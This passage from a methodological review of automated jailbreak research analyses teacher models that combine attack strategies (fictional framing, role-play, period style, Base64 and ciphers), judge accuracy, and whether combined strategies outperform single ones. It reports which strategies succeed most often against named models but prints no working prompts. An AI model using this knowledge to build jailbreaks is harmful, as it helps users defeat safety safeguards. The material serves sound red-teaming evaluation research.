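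A slightly lenient grader is enough to cause this. Suppose each strategy is present in 90% of rewrites, and the grader recognises every strategy that is there but also credits half of the missing ones. It will find each strategy in 95% of rewrites. For two strategies, it will rate 90% of rewrites as complete when 81% are. For seven, it will rate 70% as complete when 48% are.

### Refusals and unusable output

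Xiong and colleagues provide the best figure for refusals. They sent all 400 text requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, directly to Grok-2, their teacher model, to see whether it would propose a combination of principles. It refused 16 of them, or 4%. Thirteen were "standard" requests, which ask for harmful content outright, three were requests that come with background material, and none were requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

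A loss of 4% would hardly affect an average, but it isn't spread evenly. A test set that leaves out the requests the teacher refused will lack some of the most explicit ones, so it will be a little milder than the benchmark it came from. The figure also covers only the choice of strategies. Grok-2 might refuse more or less often when writing the combined prompt, and Xiong and colleagues don't report a separate rate for that step.

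Other teachers refuse more often. *MAGIC* reports a high refusal rate, without giving a number, when an ordinary instruction-following model such as Llama 3.1 8B is asked to rewrite harmful requests. Researchers usually choose a teacher because it cooperates, so published refusal rates will tend to be lower than a typical model's.

Xiong and colleagues chose Grok-2 partly for its cooperation and partly because it reliably wrote JSON, the structured format from which their program extracts the prompt. Vicuna-13B, used in earlier systems, did not do so consistently. Malformed output is easy to detect and retry, so it seldom shows up in results, but retries take time, and a measure of the teacher's reliability should count them as failures. Even valid JSON can contain an unfinished prompt, a commentary on the assignment or an answer to the seed request.

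The choice of teacher affects the outcome. The per-seed ASR against Llama 2 7B Chat was 77.0% with Grok-2 as the teacher and 67.5% with Gemini Pro 1.5. The experiment recorded only the final result, so the difference could come from any of the four factors in the yield or from less persuasive writing.

### Whether the rewrite still makes the request

To catch rewrites that have drifted from the seed request, Xiong and colleagues have a language model rate each rewrite's similarity to the request from 1 to 10, and they discard only those that score 1. In their published algorithm, the target answers before this check takes effect, and the search ends as soon as a prompt succeeds. The check therefore removes only rewrites that have already failed, mainly to stop the teacher from building on them in the next round.

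They tested its value by running 50 requests against Llama 2 7B Chat with and without it. With the similarity check, the average similarity rose from 6.36 to 8.9 and the ASR from 76% to 88%. The second change amounts to six requests, so chance may account for part of it. The first is large for a filter that removes only the lowest scores. If the discarded rewrites all scored 1 and the others averaged 8.9, the discarded share $d$ would have to satisfy

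$$d+8.9(1-d)=6.36,$$

which gives about 32%. This is a rough estimate, since the check also prevents later rewrites from inheriting the drift. It still suggests that losing the request was a common failure. The same type of score served both to filter the prompts and to measure the improvement, so someone would have to read the prompts to confirm that they had really become more faithful.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* tested its attack on Vicuna-7B with and without its filters for off-topic and low-risk rewrites. Removing the filters left the per-seed ASR unchanged but raised the average number of queries before a success from 2.46 to 3.64. The reported rates are consistent with attacks eventually succeeding on 39 of 41 requests in every version of the test. Because retries led to success on nearly every request, the filters had little room to improve the ASR.

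The number of queries is more informative. With only the off-topic filter the average was 2.95, and with only the low-risk filter it was 2.62. Suppose that the filters remove only rewrites that could never have succeeded, and that every remaining rewrite has the same chance $p$ of success. If a share $k$ of the unfiltered rewrites is usable, the average number of queries is $1/(kp)$ without filters and $1/p$ with them, so

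$$k=\frac{2.46}{3.64}\approx 0.68.$$

On these assumptions, about 32% of the unfiltered rewrites were useless. The same calculation gives 19% for the off-topic filter alone and 28% for the low-risk filter alone. These add up to more than 32%, so many bad rewrites would have failed both checks. The match with the estimate from Xiong and colleagues' figures is probably partly luck, because the systems used different teachers and defined drift differently. Still, both estimates suggest that a researcher who skips this check could send the target many prompts that test nothing.

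The filters also raised a harder measure, the average success rate at finding between one and five clearly different attacks on the same request within thirty tries, from 83.4% to 86.8%. Neither measure accounts for the extra rewrites the teacher has to generate to replace the discarded ones.

Replacing failed rewrites can change what the test covers. When a WildTeaming rewrite fails a filter, the system starts over with a newly drawn set of strategies. Combinations that often lose the request are therefore less common among the finished prompts than among the original draws. A report that lists only the strategies the system could draw would not show this difference.

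Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale, applying 912 sets of strategies to 125 harmful requests to produce 114,000 rewrites. Each set contained several tactics extracted from the WildTeaming data. Their metric, OPTIMUS, starts from two scores. The similarity score $S$, which ranges from 0 to 1, compares the embeddings of the seed request and the rewrite. The harmfulness score $H$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the rewrite, read on its own, is unsafe.

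The similarity score can detect a change of subject. If a letter is supposed to contain a request for the novel's ending but is about the weather instead, $S$ will usually be low. But an embedding reflects the whole text, so a long scene about a reading club can also score low even if it keeps the request intact, because the request is a small part of it. The score can also be too high, as with "Please don't tell me how the novel ends", which closely resembles the seed request but means the opposite.

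The problem is clearest with encodings. Base64 is a standard encoding that a computer can reverse exactly, so the whole request can be recovered. Yet in a comparison with other attack methods, Hossain and colleagues found that Base64 prompts had an average similarity to the original request of only 0.10, versus 0.78 for PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary prose.

The harmfulness score measures how openly dangerous a rewrite looks, so a low score can mean that the teacher disguised the request well or removed it altogether. Hossain and colleagues found that a small safety classifier tended to label the combined prompts benign in categories such as password cracking. They suggest that combining strategies can mask malicious intent, which is possible, but prompts that had lost their intent would get the same labels.

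OPTIMUS merges the two scores. Its core is

$$\frac{2S(1-H)}{S+(1-H)},$$

which is high when the rewrite is similar to the seed and looks safe. Two penalties then reduce the score for near copies and for prompts that look too harmless. The best result comes at about $S=0.57$ and $H=0.43$. This rewards a particular kind of disguise, and a rewrite can reach those values whether or not its request is intact.

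Only 24,220 of the 114,912 prompts in their full collection, or 21%, reached the two upper bands of the score. This is not the share of faithful rewrites, because a faithful rewrite can miss those bands by being too open, too close to the original or too long. Hossain and colleagues had people check which type of cyberattack each prompt in a sample of 300 belonged to, but they did not include a human evaluation of the generated rewrites.

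None of these checks measures whether the teacher applied the assigned strategies. An unchanged copy of "How does the novel end?" would get full marks for similarity from Xiong and colleagues' judge. An unchanged copy of a harmful seed request should pass both WildTeaming filters, since it is on topic and plainly risky. OPTIMUS would penalise the copy for being too similar, but its score would not distinguish a rewrite with two strategies from one with five. A teacher that changes very little can therefore score well on preserving intent while failing at its main task of applying the strategies.

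### Labelling the strategies in finished rewrites

The direct way to check fidelity is to read each rewrite and record the strategies in it. *MAGIC* does this with a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which sorts rewrites into 20 subcategories, such as role-playing, a false premise or translation. The last subcategory is for texts that match none of the others. The model has to quote the words that support each label. If it assigns high confidence to two or more subcategories, it gives the rewrite a "hybrid" label that lists them all.

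The researchers applied these labels to the attacker's prompts at 15 points during training. An attacker that started as an ordinary model came to rely on a few strategies, especially invented situations that call for a decision. One that had first trained on examples of rewriting moved from a few common strategies to a broader mixture. The paper reports these results as shifts in the distribution of labels. It gives examples of combined strategies, such as role-play with translation, but not the overall share of prompts that combine them. It also describes no comparison with human labels.

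Such a comparison is needed because some of the subcategories overlap. One covers requests for a fixed output template, with a JSON template as its example, and another covers requests for structured formats such as JSON, so a single instruction about JSON could be labelled a hybrid. The labelling model's output is also somewhat random, so it may not give the same prompt the same label twice. In Damianakis and Psounis's work on prompt injection, a model's labels agreed well with one author's, but that study used a different model and different categories.

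The "none of these" subcategory cannot serve as a measure of failure either. It combines refusals, direct answers and rewrites that have lost their meaning, which are different outcomes in the yield. It also applies only if the labeller finds no strategy. A period letter from an invented reader who asks what the novel is about would probably count as role-playing, even though the original request is gone.

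*MAGIC* cannot show fidelity in any case, because its attacker chooses its own approach. The labels reveal which strategies are present, but there is no assignment to compare them with. If a teacher receives a set of strategies $T$ and a labeller finds the set $L$ in the rewrite, then

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{|T\cap L|}{|T|}.$$

Suppose the teacher has to use a fictional setting, a period style and flattery, but the labeller finds a fictional setting, a period style and a claim of urgency. Fidelity is two thirds because the rewrite uses two of the three assigned strategies. The rewrite still contains three strategies, so counting them without checking which were assigned would miss the error.

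### An experiment that would measure fidelity

Apparently no published study reports how faithfully a model applies its assigned strategies as their number grows. Xiong and colleagues instruct their teacher to apply all the chosen principles at once but do not report whether it did. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained through self-play and calls it highly controllable when given examples or high-level guidance on strategy. This is encouraging, but following a general direction is easier than fitting five named strategies into one prompt.

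The missing experiment would not need a target model. It could use 200 seed requests, half of them harmful and half harmless stand-ins like the question about the novel. The teacher would rewrite each request twice for each number of assigned strategies (zero, one, two, three, five and seven). That makes 400 rewrites for each number of strategies and 2,400 in all. With 400 rewrites, the margin of error for a percentage is about five points, or slightly more because rewrites of the same request resemble each other.

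The strategies should come from a short inventory with written definitions, and the researchers should exclude incompatible pairs beforehand. Each longer list should contain the shorter one. If a request has "period style" as its single strategy, the lists of two, three, five and seven strategies for that request should include it too. The researchers can then see whether the teacher still applies the style as the list grows. Every strategy should appear in each position equally often, so that an easy one doesn't always come first.

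The teacher should get one attempt at each rewrite, and every output should stay in the data, including refusals and malformed text. Two people who don't know which strategies were assigned would then label the strategies they find in each rewrite. They would also label rewrites made with no assigned strategy, as a baseline. If a third of the baseline rewrites contain a fictional setting, finding one in a combined prompt is weak evidence that the teacher followed its instructions.

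Other readers should judge intent separately. They could first write down what a full answer to the rewrite would contain, then see the seed request and decide whether that answer would fulfil it. This would catch the letter that asks what the novel is about, without penalising a long scene for using different words. Encoded prompts would have to be decoded first.

A model could label the data in larger studies once its labels had matched the human ones separately for each number of strategies. Overall agreement would not be enough, because the leniency that Harada and colleagues found in GPT-4o distorted the results more with ten instructions than with five. They also fitted a statistical model to answers with up to five instructions, and its predictions of the share of answers that followed all ten instructions were off by 15 percentage points on average. The researchers should therefore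 test long lists directly instead of extrapolating from short ones.

The results should include fidelity and all four factors of the yield for each number of strategies. Comparing harmful requests with harmless ones would help separate reluctance from inability. A teacher that applies five strategies for the novel but only three for a harmful request may be holding back without openly refusing.

Harada and colleagues' two estimates would then help to explain any decline. If the product of the single-strategy rates is too high but the product of the rates measured at the same list length is accurate, the teacher is getting worse at each strategy as the list grows. A stronger teacher or shorter lists might solve that. If the second estimate is also too high, some strategies probably make the teacher less likely to apply others, and the researchers should look for the pairs that seldom appear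 together.

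## How an attack is judged successful and how judging errors distort comparisons

The novel assistant may respond to a combined prompt by refusing to reveal the ending, by revealing it, or by writing a period letter about the reading club's last meeting that leaves the ending out. Wei and colleagues sorted answers into three categories that allow for this, and Doumbouya and colleagues adopted their scheme for H4RM3L. An answer is a refusal, a harmful answer that is clearly on topic for the seed request, or "unclear", which covers everything else. Only harmful, on-topic answers count as successes.

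An answer that neither refuses nor fulfils the seed request can be called a non-answer. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits these into irrelevant, unhelpful and incorrect answers. If the request is for a novel's ending, the assistant might discuss another novel (irrelevant), say only that everything turns out well in the last chapter (unhelpful), or invent an ending (incorrect).

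### Why combined prompts tend to draw more non-answers

Sometimes the rewritten prompt leaves out the original request. Even when the request is still there, a prompt that asks for a period letter between club members gives the target model several things to do, and the model can do most of them without revealing anything. A complicated prompt can also confuse a weaker model.

Liu and colleagues ran five attack methods on 200 harmful requests and had five graduate students judge the answers. When PAIR failed, most targets had refused. ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon, which disguise requests more heavily, drew fewer refusals but more irrelevant and unhelpful answers. ReNeLLM rewords a request and nests it in another task, which sometimes changed the request's meaning. CodeChameleon wraps the request in code and encryption, which weaker models struggled to decode. Even models that understood a heavily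 disguised prompt often gave incomplete answers. PAIR's prompts usually contain several strategies too, so these results are evidence about heavier disguise rather than a clean comparison of one strategy with two.

*Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026) bundles a harmful task with other tasks and scores how fully each answer carries out the harmful one. The average score fell as the bundles grew. Refusals count as zero in that average, so more frequent refusals may account for some of the decline.

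Single strategies can have the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The per-seed ASR was 96.0% under a judge that only looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% under one that scored the content of the answers. The researchers read 50 answers, and in 31 of them the target had just translated the request back into English.

### How well judges match people

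Doumbouya and colleagues used GPT-4 as their judge. To check it, they labelled 122 answers themselves. They sampled these from a pool with equal numbers from each of the three classes and six target models. Between one and seven people labelled each answer, giving 576 labels, and they took the consensus as the correct verdict.

GPT-4 was right 78% of the time. Of the answers it called harmful, 72% were harmful (its precision), and it found 76% of the harmful answers (its recall). The sample contained only about forty harmful answers, so GPT-4's recall has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. The human labellers had an accuracy of 93%, a precision of 91% and a recall of 87%, but these figures are slightly too high because each person's label helped to form the consensus they were scored against.

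The false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless answers that the judge calls harmful, matters most when real successes are rare. The H4RM3L paper doesn't report this rate. If GPT-4 called a third of the sampled answers harmful, the published figures imply a rate of about 14%.

Newer judges do better on some tests. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges against the same human labels. The best, JADES, breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. On 400 answers, including refusals, it was 92.3% accurate with a false-positive rate of 5.8%. A second set of 330 answers had no refusals. People had labelled 73 of them successful, so a judge that rejected every answer would have been 78% accurate. A judge from the JailbreakBench test suite, which gives one overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate on this set, but only 64.7%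 of the successes it reported were real.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more pessimistic. It reports human labels for 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and the human labelers agreed with the judge on only 1,437. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance. This test was hard because the first judge had already removed most of the obvious refusals, but combined prompts may also produce fewer of these easy cases.

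Researchers also cannot rely on agreement between judges, because the judges in this study agreed almost unanimously on several kinds of request and were still wrong.

Human labellers also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two labellers agreed with each other on 76.0% of answers, while a model judge agreed with one of them on 82.3% and the other on 81.2%. Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts an answer as harmful if the target tried to comply, even if the instructions in the answer wouldn't work, whereas Liu and colleagues would call the same answer incorrect and the attack unsuccessful.

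### Correcting the observed success rate

If $R$ is the judge's recall, $F$ its false-positive rate and $\theta$ the true per-attempt ASR, the expected observed rate is

$$\text{observed}=R\,\theta+F(1-\theta).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues derive this for a single answer to each request. Take GPT-4's recall of 0.76 and assume a false-positive rate of 0.10. A true rate of 5% then appears as

$$0.76\times0.05+0.10\times0.95=0.133,$$

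or 13%. About 71% of the reported successes are false, even though 72% were real in the H4RM3L validation sample. The judge is no worse here, but there are far more failures for it to mistake for successes.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) inverts the formula to estimate the true rate:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\text{observed}-F}{R-F}.$$

With the right error rates, this recovers 5%. If the researcher assumes a false-positive rate of 12%, the estimate falls to 2%, and at 14% it becomes negative. When success rates are low, a small error in the judge's assumed false-positive rate can affect the estimate more than the attack's real effect does.

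A judge's estimated margin of error may hold only for a narrow range of true success rates. *ATTCK-R* (2026) reports a judge with a false-positive rate of about 12% that misses about 15% of real successes, and estimates that these errors shift the ASR by around 2.5 percentage points. By the formula above, the shift is that small only when the true rate is between about 35% and 54%, whereas a true rate of 5% would be measured as 16%.

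False positives inflate per-seed ASR more when each seed gets more attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of failures, independently each time, a target that never complies would still have a per-seed ASR of 65% after ten attempts. This inflation also appeared when Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 unchanged requests. Per-seed ASR was 100% with the refusal-phrase judge, 50% with the content-based judge, and about 42% according to one researcher's informal reading.

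### When the judge makes more mistakes on combined prompts

Judging errors that are equally common for both kinds of prompt make a difference between them harder to detect, while errors that are more common for combined prompts can create a false difference.

Suppose a judge accepts 76% of real successes, 20% of non-answers and 1% of refusals, whatever the prompt. Single-strategy and combined prompts both succeed 5% of the time, but the combined prompts get fewer refusals and more non-answers:

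| | Single-strategy prompts | Combined prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 80% | 30% |
| Non-answers | 15% | 65% |
| Real successes | 5% | 5% |
| False-positive rate | 4% | 14% |
| Observed success rate | 7.6% | 17.1% |

The observed rate more than doubles although the prompts are equally effective. The judge treats each type of answer the same way for both groups, so using one judge throughout does not solve the problem. Equal accuracy wouldn't solve it either, as Chouldechova and colleagues show with an example in which two targets each comply half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both, but the observed rates are 46% and 60%.

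Liu and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 Turbo show a similar distortion. These are the success rates for three attack methods according to people and four automatic judges:

| Judge | PAIR | ReNeLLM | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.0% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| Refusal phrases | 55.0% | 82.0% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4 | 24.5% | 56.5% | 50.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 23.0% | 55.0% | 38.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 22.0% | 21.0% | 9.0% |

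Human raters found CodeChameleon about as successful as PAIR, but GPT-4 rated it twice as successful. StrongREJECT, which scores answers for detail as well as refusal, gave CodeChameleon a score close to the human one but rated PAIR much too high. A researcher could therefore conclude that heavier disguise, like CodeChameleon's, helps or hurts depending on the judge. Part of each gap between automated and human scores arises because the human raters applied a strict standard, counting an attack as successful only if the instructions were accurate and usable.

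Correcting both groups with the same error rates can make the comparison less accurate. In the invented example, the average false-positive rate is 9%. Using it for both groups gives corrected success rates of about −2% for single-strategy prompts and 12% for combined ones, so the false advantage of combined prompts grows from 9.5 percentage points to 14. Using each group's own false-positive rate, 4% for single-strategy prompts and 14% for combined ones, gives the correct success rate of 5% for both.

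Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a shared correction can reverse a comparison. The study compared two models on exam questions with known answers. In one subject, where the judge recognised correct answers much better for one model than for the other, the shared correction ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

To compare prompts fairly, people should label separate random samples of answers to single-strategy and combined prompts, including answers the judge rejected. The samples have to be large. If the judge's false-positive rate is 14% on 200 labelled failures, the margin of error is about five percentage points. In the example above, that error could move the corrected rate for combined prompts by about seven points, which is more than the true rate.

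### Harmful answers that do not fulfil the seed request

A judge can compare an answer with the seed request or decide only whether the answer is harmful. The two methods can give different verdicts on the same answer. Liu and colleagues describe a prompt about physical assault that drew an answer about assault on the internet. The answer was harmful but did not fulfil the seed request.

In the novel example, the assistant might reveal the ending of the author's previous book. The publisher would want to know about this, but the rewrite still failed to get the new book's ending. If researchers count this as a success, they reward a teacher for drifting towards requests the target answers more readily.

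A judge can check whether an answer addresses the original request only if it is given that request. The H4RM3L judge compares the answer with the original request. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a safety classifier the rewritten prompt and the answer, so the classifier cannot check whether the two have moved away from the original request. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) gives its judges only the answer. Two of them, GPT-4o and GPT-5, agreed fairly well, with scores between 0.70 and 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because neither was given the original request, their agreement does not show that the answers addressed it.

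Judging harmfulness alone can also miss successes, since dangerous instructions may be written in neutral language. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 2.5% of PAIR's answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, whereas people counted 8.0% as successful. The judge in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, made the opposite mistake and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe answers. All 43 began with a refusal and went on to discuss the same subject harmlessly, for example by explaining why the requested act was dangerous.

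### Graded scores

A yes-or-no verdict treats a hint and a full set of instructions alike. StrongREJECT gives partial credit instead. Its judge first decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With $r=1$ for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and ratings $s$ and $c$, the score is

$$z=(1-r)\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

Nguyen and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success. A graceful letter that hints at a happy ending might get 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness, which gives exactly 0.5 and fails. A letter that describes an invented ending in detail could get 5 for both and score 1, because neither rating measures accuracy. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes a proposal by Cai and colleagues that would catch this by scoring separately whether the answer broke a safeguard, had enough substance to be useful, and was accurate.

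Researchers still need a cut-off to calculate a success rate. In *RASET* (2026), requiring a quality score of at least 4 out of 5 agreed best with human verdicts. Requiring a 5 removed the false positives but missed less detailed harmful answers. *ATTCK-R* prefers a yes-or-no verdict because even experts disagree about where a mild violation becomes a severe one. Publishing the full distribution of scores, with separate counts for refusals and non-answers, would let readers see whether a higher ASR depends on the cut-off.

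### Whether a target that complies still answers well

Combined prompts may get past a safeguard but leave the target model unable to give a good answer. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, measured this drop in performance using five multiple-choice science tests, mostly in biology. Because the questions have known answers, the researchers didn't need a judge to assess harm. They compared Claude models' accuracy on the plain questions with their accuracy under 28 jailbreaks, some of which combined several strategies.

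Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model in the study, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points). Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as possible, lost an average of 7.7% (7.1 points). Multiple-choice tests somewhat understate the damage, because a model can guess correctly without understanding the question.

Scores generally fell more on tests that demanded more reasoning. Across all the models, the relative loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. The researchers treat this pattern as suggestive because it rests on only five tests. In a preliminary trial on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost an average of 40%.

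Longer jailbreaks also tended to reduce accuracy more. The rank correlation between the amount of text a jailbreak added and the loss of accuracy was 0.69, where 1 would mean that every longer jailbreak reduced accuracy more than every shorter one. Combined prompts are usually longer, so they might reduce accuracy more, but 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, which weaker models often failed to decode. For the models above Haiku, jailbreaks without ciphers generally reduced accuracy by less than 10%. The attack that best evaded Anthropic's filters reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%.

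Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and kept the best result for each jailbreak, so their figures describe what a persistent attacker could get. A single attempt would often do worse. The jailbreaks were fixed templates, so the study does not measure the further loss when a teacher model drops part of the request.

The larger losses in weaker models fit Wei and colleagues' explanation of why their combinations failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A judge that requires a competent answer can make combined prompts look less effective against a weaker model, even if that model's safeguards failed as often as a stronger model's.

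## Whether combined strategies succeed more often than single ones

### What a combined prompt has to beat

Suppose a tester has 100 seed requests. A fictional setting works on 10 of them and a period style works on 15. The obvious test of a combined prompt is whether it works on more than 15, the score of the better strategy. But the tester can also try the two strategies one after the other. If they succeed independently, the share of requests on which at least one works is

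$$1-(1-0.10)(1-0.15)=0.235.$$

A combined prompt that works on 20% of requests is therefore stronger than either strategy alone, but the tester would succeed on more requests by using the two separately.

Independence is only an assumption here. If the period style works on every request that the fictional setting works on, at least one strategy works on 15% of requests. If no request is vulnerable to both, that figure is 25%. Researchers who have run each strategy alone can count the requests that at least one of them broke instead of assuming independence.

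A combined prompt can also be useful when it succeeds less often than the single strategies. If it works on only 12 of 100 requests, but both single strategies failed on eight of those, it raises the share of requests the tester can break by eight percentage points. Readers can see this gain only if they know which requests each prompt worked on, as well as how many.

The comparison must also use the same number of attempts. The 23.5% above comes from two attempts per request. If attempts are independent, a combined prompt needs a success rate of only 12.5% per attempt to reach the same figure in two tries. Under the same assumption, two tries with the period style alone would reach 27.8%, so repeating the strongest prompt would be the best plan. Varying the strategy helps because real attempts are related, and if one period letter fails on a request, the next will probably fail too.

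These differences soon disappear with more attempts. A prompt with a 10% chance of success has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts, since $1-0.9^{25}=0.928$. A single-strategy prompt that works 15% of the time looks much weaker if it gets only one attempt, even though it has a higher success rate per attempt.

Wei and colleagues tested hand-built attacks in 2023, giving each attack one answer per request. A combination of three techniques passed the easier test of beating the best of the three alone. It succeeded on 56% of requests on GPT-4, compared with 34% for the best single technique, and on 66% compared with 38% on Claude v1.3. Results were mixed on the harder test of beating all three tried separately. If the techniques succeeded independently, at least one would have worked on about 61% of requests on GPT-4 and 48% on Claude. The combination did clearly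 better than that on Claude but slightly worse on GPT-4, where the shortfall was fewer than two of the 32 requests.

### Pairs of strategies against each of their parts

The most direct comparison is in *Compositional Jailbreaking*. The researchers built 12 strategies, each carried out by a language model with its own instructions, and tested all 132 ordered pairs on 520 harmful requests. In each pair, the second strategy rewrote the output of the first. The targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model.

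A pair of strategies counted as an improvement only if traces of both survived in the prompt and the prompts where they did succeeded more often than either strategy alone. Depending on the target, only 5% to 14% of pairs met both conditions. No pair succeeded more often than both of its strategies alone on all three targets.

Unlike most work in this area, the study checked whether the strategies were present in the combined prompts. Its classifiers agreed with human labels 91.7% of the time on 266 of these prompts. Many pairs failed the check. For example, when the first step scrambled the characters of a request, the second strategy was seldom recognisable. The researchers then dropped every pair that had fewer prompts containing both strategies than the median pair for that target. If the 5% to 14% refers to all 132 pairs, as their formula suggests, the share among the pairs they kept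 was roughly twice as high. Part of the low share therefore comes from pairs that were rarely combined successfully.

The rest comes largely from one strategy, a fictional setting, which alone succeeded on 63.1% of requests for DeepSeek's model, 69.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 46.6% for GPT-4 Turbo. The other eleven strategies averaged between 3% and 10%. Adding a fictional setting to a weak strategy therefore raised its success rate substantially, but the pair generally did worse than the fictional setting alone. Researchers who compared the pair only with the weaker strategy would have attributed the improvement to the combination.

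The 5% to 14% estimate is still uncertain. A pair qualified if it beat both strategies by any margin. With 134 complete prompts, the median for DeepSeek's model, and a success rate near 10%, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so some pairs may have qualified or missed out by chance. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the combined rate covers only the requests for which both strategies survived, while the single rates cover all 520. Those requests may have been easier or harder than average. The study also tested only whether a pair beat the better of its two strategies. Fewer pairs would pass if they had to succeed more often than trying both strategies in separate prompts.

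The method also puts combinations at a disadvantage. Each step rewrites the prompt it receives without any information about the steps before or after it. A teacher that combines two strategies in one rewrite can avoid some of the damage this causes.

Human attackers can also combine strategies, and their results show no clear advantage for doing so. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, participants tried to break a model's restrictions in nine tasks, and the researchers recorded which techniques they used alone and together. Lexical techniques on their own worked in 12 of 41 uses (29%), and incremental poisoning worked in 12 of 36 (33%). With one unusually easy task excluded, the best composite strategy, a version of the "Do Anything Now" prompts, succeeded 31.8% of the time. However, participants chose their own techniques. They may have combined several only after simpler attempts had failed,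 which would have meant that combinations were used on harder cases.

### Attack programs with more steps

The main evidence in favour of combining strategies comes from Doumbouya and colleagues. They grouped 10,460 of their attack programs by how many functions each contained, and found that the mean attack success rate generally rose with the number of functions. They took this as support for the hypothesis that composing attacks makes them more successful. With so many programs, the overall trend is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could plausibly be due to how the programs were produced.

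In the search, a language model writes new programs from known attacks and from earlier programs that beat the average, and the best version of the search favors examples with high scores. Programs from late rounds therefore build on many earlier successes. If the language model also tends to add a function whenever it adapts an example, late programs will be both longer and more successful. The average success rate would then rise with the number of functions even if the extra functions had no effect.

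Success rose over the rounds. The twenty best programs averaged more than 80% by the tenth round against GPT-4o, but took more than sixty rounds to reach that level against Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B. A fairer analysis would compare programs of different lengths from the same round and for the same target. Mixing six targets can create a misleading trend between length and success, for example if the searches against the easier models happened to produce longer programs.

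Each program's score comes from only five requests, so it can take just six values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. A program that really works on 20% of requests has a 26% chance of scoring 40% or more. This inflates any list of programs chosen for high scores, including the 2,656 with an estimated success rate of at least 40%. It doesn't distort averages over whole groups in the same way, because lucky and unlucky scores cancel out. Luck also affects which programs become examples for later rounds.

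Doumbouya and colleagues retested the ten best programs for each target on 50 requests. The highest success rates were 94% for GPT-4o, 90% for Llama 3 70B and 44% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Some programs had scored 100% against Claude 3 Sonnet during the search. Part of the drop may be because those earlier scores were lucky, but Anthropic had also noticed the harmful output and added filters to the researchers' account, so the two Claude results aren't comparable.

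These tests confirm that the search finds strong attacks. On every target, the best new program beat the best of 22 existing attacks by 10 to 50 percentage points. But the new programs, unlike the existing attacks, had gone through many rounds of selection against their target, so the gap can't be credited to composition alone.

Prompt length is another possible explanation. Prompts with more functions are usually longer, and the added text might help an attack by making the request less conspicuous, whatever strategy the text belongs to. Counting the functions in a prompt does not separate the effect of length from the effect of combining strategies.

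Because the attacks are programs, a direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could take a successful program, delete one function at a time, and run every version on the same new requests. If the program succeeds as often without a function, that function contributed nothing. Replacing the function with neutral text of the same length would show whether it helped only by making the prompt longer.

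### One strategy against three under random selection

Zymet and colleagues avoid the selection problem. In one part of their study, they drew a harmful request at random from the WildTeaming data along with either one or three tactics, and asked the open model Mixtral 8x7B to write the prompt. Nothing in this part of the study learned from earlier successes. Each condition had 10,000 trials, and each trial counted as one attempt:

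| Target | Successes with one tactic | Successes with three tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,521 | 2,503 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,830 | 1,771 |

Asking for three tactics instead of one gave a slightly lower per-attempt ASR on both targets. The margin of error on each difference is a little over one percentage point, so neither is clearly different from zero. On these figures, any benefit from asking for three tactics is at most about one point on Mistral-7B and half a point on Llama-3.3-70B.

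This is good evidence that telling this teacher, Mixtral, to use more tactics doesn't help. It is weaker evidence about prompts that actually contain more strategies, because Zymet and colleagues did not measure how faithfully Mixtral followed its assigned tactics. Mixtral may have left out some of the three tactics, and it certainly added some of its own when it was assigned only one. The paper prints three example prompts, each with one assigned tactic. In two of them Mixtral also dictated how the answer should begin, and in two it claimed a research purpose, although the assigned tactics asked for neither. If this is typical, both conditions contained combined prompts, which would hide much of any real difference between them.

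The three tactics may also have overlapped, since many of the 13,311 tactics in the pool are similar. When Zymet and colleagues clustered the tactics behind successful attacks from a learning version of their system, 31% were fictitious framing, 27% role-playing and 22% obfuscation. If random draws followed similar proportions, more than half of all sets of three would contain at least two tactics from the same family.

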